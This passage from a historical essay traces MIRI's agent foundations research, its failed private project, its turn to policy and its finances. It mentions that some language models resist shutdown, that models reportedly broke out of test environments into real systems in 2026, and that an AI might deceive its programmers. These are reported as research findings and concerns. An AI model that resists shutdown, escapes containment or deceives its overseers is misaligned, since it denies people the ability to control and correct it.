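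Some of the recruits later did influential work in a different style from MIRI's. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who joined in 2018, and Jeremy Schlatter, who joined in 2019, were two of the three researchers who later found that some frontier language models resist shutdown. Evan Hubinger, who also joined in 2019, now leads alignment science at Anthropic, a major AI company.

### From the 2014 agenda to "Embedded Agency"

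In 2018, Garrabrant and Demski published "Embedded Agency", which recast the agent foundations agenda as several approaches to the single unsolved problem of describing good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Logical uncertainty became part of "embedded world-models", Vingean reflection became part of "robust delegation", and decision theory kept its name.

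The fourth heading, *subsystem alignment*, had no clear counterpart in the 2014 agenda. It concerns parts of an agent that pursue their own goals, which Taylor, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had been studying in April 2017. Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). Training selects a network that does well on its examples, and that network may itself be a planner with a goal. If engineers train a program to leave mazes whose exits are always green, it may learn to head for green things, and nobody will notice until it meets a maze with a green wall and a red exit. Garrabrant considered the paper about as important as "Embedded Agency" for explaining what makes alignment hard.

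MIRI kept scoring its public research from 1 to 5. Garrabrant made the forecasts for 2018 and then judged the results.

| Area | Forecast for 2018 | Achieved | An example of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 | A prisoner's dilemma in which agents pay to model each other |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 | A version of logical induction that follows the ordinary rules of probability |
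| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 | A proof about logically uncertain agents that trust successors like themselves |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 | Early work on learned optimization |
| Other | 2 | 2 | "Embedded Agency" |

No area beat its forecast, and three fell short. The scores understate what MIRI did, because it kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected. For the same reason, MIRI made no forecasts for 2019, so outsiders lost one of the few regular measures they had of its progress.

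The mathematical work continued alongside MIRI's private research. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) picks out two theories from that year. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy (the Vadim Kosoy of the 2016 review) and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. This limitation was one of the faults in Solomonoff's predictor. A hypothesis in their theory can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst that the open part allows.

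Journals also accepted some of the older work. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in its field, accepted a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. This slightly weakens Dewey's observation that professional philosophers had ignored MIRI's decision theory. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised paper by Kosoy and Appel on estimating the answers to hard calculations. It apparently grew out of "Optimal Predictors", the draft that had divided the 2016 reviewers.

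Around December 2018, Demski moved away from updateless decision theory, which was part of the programme, and towards approaches in which learning and decision-making are a single problem. He has since returned to updateless agents in his work on trust.

### The research MIRI kept private

MIRI's largest project from 2017 to 2020 was the new research it had begun in private, which it described only in outline. It wanted new foundations for optimization (the search for good solutions) and ways of building parts of a thinking system so that people could see how they worked. Much of the programming was in Haskell, a language suited to code with strong mathematical guarantees. Soares later said he had hoped to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, one that did not rely on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections during training.

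MIRI's reports became gradually less hopeful. MIRI called its 2018 progress steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. A year later Soares said that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. He described noticing, for example, that three apparently different problems all required the same branch of mathematics. He still expected exciting results "reasonably soon". In December 2020 he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

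Soares did not know whether the research had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. If MIRI had executed the idea badly, another group could reasonably try again, but if the theory was wrong, that group would be wasting its time. Outsiders can't investigate, because MIRI never published most of the research. MIRI spent about $17 million in total from 2018 to 2020, and although that also paid for much else, donors got an unusually small public record of what their money had bought. To its credit, MIRI announced the failure plainly and while it still had the money to do something else.

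In April 2017 MIRI had concluded that if AGI came early, it would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. But MIRI spent most of its effort over the next three years trying to replace the foundations of that machine learning. It hoped to steer the field towards systems that people could understand, but the sooner AGI arrived, the less time there would be to build an alternative and persuade anyone to use it. Soares cited the lack of time as part of the reason for stopping the work.

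After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals too. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 research and some looked for new ideas. MIRI had planned to add another ten researchers by the end of 2021, but its team peaked in 2020. Its spending fell from $7.7 million that year to $5.4 million in 2022.

### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing down why it thought the situation was so bad. Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood far better how to control it.

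Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The second was that the public had listened. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

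MIRI already wanted to end the period of danger from AI in 2017, so this was less of a break with its earlier strategy than it looks. It had hoped to end that period with a carefully limited AGI, and now hoped that governments would end it by treaty. Bourgon thought such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

MIRI's forecasts of AGI also changed. In 2017 its researchers collectively thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, because one person expected it to take 52.

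Some people disagreed with the change of course. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, thought that MIRI's longer-run advantage was in research, including experiments, and that scientific advisers and AI laboratories needed technical evidence more than philosophical arguments. A commenter on the announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter argued that a lack of progress among a few like-minded people was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless, since physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein dispensed with it. This is a good argument for more variety in the field, but it doesn't show that MIRI's own researchers were likely to succeed if they carried on.

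The agent foundations team stayed the same size after 2020, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered refocusing the team, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of work for over a month, had no new funding yet, and had lost much of the first half of the year to discussions about the decision and then to job and grant applications.

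### MIRI today, and who does the research now

MIRI is larger and richer than it was in 2017. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, roughly four times its 2017 budget. Its *Team* page listed 26 people in May 2026, including five in leadership. Bourgon runs the organisation, Soares is president, and Yudkowsky is still there.

MIRI drew on its reserves in 2024, when it had revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million, according to ProPublica. It expected to have $10 million left at the end of 2025 if it raised nothing more. Its December fundraiser then brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, on top of the $10 million from Moskovitz. Adding these gifts to the expected $10 million gives reserves of about $26 million, enough for three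 years at the 2026 budget.

Little of this money goes to mathematics. The budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but the research is mostly on governance, such as how countries could verify that nobody was secretly training a powerful AI system. On its research page, MIRI describes alignment work as "a fairly small part" of its activities. Eisenstat and Fallenstein were still on the research staff in May 2026.

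MIRI's best-known recent product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in 2025. MIRI has also drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes that people who come for the other subjects will take the risk of extinction more seriously.

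MIRI's leaders had believed in agent foundations research most, but they stopped paying for most of it because they thought time was too short. The research now continues at Resolution, whose team includes Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat. Coefficient Giving, the successor to MIRI's sceptical funder, supports it as one part of a much larger programme.

Some newer work also seeks guarantees, as MIRI did, but doesn't start from MIRI's problems. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, wants AI systems with safety properties that people specify in advance and can analyse before use. Its model is cryptography, in which researchers turned vague ideas such as secrecy into exact definitions and then built tools that meet them. It also plans to study which guarantees are impossible, and whether safe parts remain safe when combined. Unlike the 2014 agenda, its goals include working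 demonstrations in real systems, which is close to what Dewey had asked for.

### The sceptics' forecasts

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But deep learning has advanced well beyond its most famous success of 2016, a program that could only play Go. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. That summer, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

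The condition in the reviewers' forecast now looks much more likely to come true. The forecast was about what would follow, which is harder to check. The best support for it comes from MIRI, which decided in 2024 that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. The two sides still disagree about what this means. Most of the advisors thought the agenda's problems were not crucial to making AI safe. MIRI's leaders think people need a far deeper understanding than they have, and should stop building more powerful systems until they get it.

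Nobody can score Dewey's 10% estimate, because it assumed that researchers would bring HRAD to maturity, and they haven't. MIRI gave up on the work mainly because it expected results to come too late.

If Resolution's founders are right that no nonprofit in alignment theory has yet affected deep learning at the largest scale, developers built the most capable systems in the world without a theory of logical uncertainty or a new decision theory. That is strong evidence that such theories are not needed to make AI capable, and fairly strong evidence against the hope that they would steer the field towards a different kind of AI. It is weak evidence about safety, because MIRI claimed that people who build AI this way will fail to align systems smarter than themselves, and the success of weaker systems can't settle that.

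Ideas can also influence a field without anyone applying a theorem. "Risks from Learned Optimization" grew partly out of MIRI's work on agents with misaligned parts, but it is about the training of neural networks. By the end of 2019 MIRI was pleased with how much new discussion and research the paper had prompted elsewhere, and the paper's first author went on to a senior alignment post at Anthropic. This suggests that counting only the theorems in use would miss some of what MIRI contributed, though it doesn't show that the work has made any particular model safer.

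Dewey had put more hope in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Human feedback has worked well enough to turn language models into widely used products. But he also hoped that a system would recognise an unfamiliar situation and check with a person before acting. A model that leaves its test environment and enters other people's computers has not done that. The failures may have had ordinary causes, such as a model treating a security barrier as another obstacle to its task. They would still resemble MIRI's old example of an evolved circuit that ended up working as a radio, because in both cases a strong search found a solution that the designers had not meant to allow.

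The same incidents also fit fairly well with Dewey's expectation that many dangerous failures would first appear in systems weak enough for researchers to respond. People noticed these failures, and the companies made them public. People in the industry now openly disagree about whether the response can be fast enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees, one of them Hubinger, had publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said.

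Others who work on alignment are also worried about the pace. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded a nonprofit, Sequent, in June because "alignment is not on track". Anthropic said the same month that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. By autumn, MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. This suggests that Dewey's preferred approach has not yet given the people who use it the confidence he hoped for. It doesn't show that he chose the wrong approach, since HRAD produced nothing that would have prevented the incidents.

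### AI that proves theorems

MIRI had chosen well-posed mathematical problems partly because outside mathematicians could work on them. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems and could do some of this work, which changed one of the assumptions behind MIRI's research.

A proof is also one of the few things people can safely accept from a machine they don't trust. Soares and Fallenstein had worried about leaving alignment problems to AI systems that might deceive their programmers. A proof written in a formal language removes part of this worry, because a simple program can check every step regardless of the AI system's motives.

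But the check covers only the proof, not whether the theorem is about the right thing. An AI system could correctly prove that a design meets a definition of corrigibility that has a gap like the ones Soares and colleagues found in 2015. Much of the trouble with MIRI's two agendas was of this kind. The machine learning agenda suffered from problems that nobody could yet state exactly, and the 2016 reviewers complained more often that MIRI's definitions missed the point than that its proofs were wrong. Faster proofs will help most with questions that researchers have already stated exactly, such as how quickly a practical relative of logical induction could learn, while the other questions still need someone to find the right definitions.
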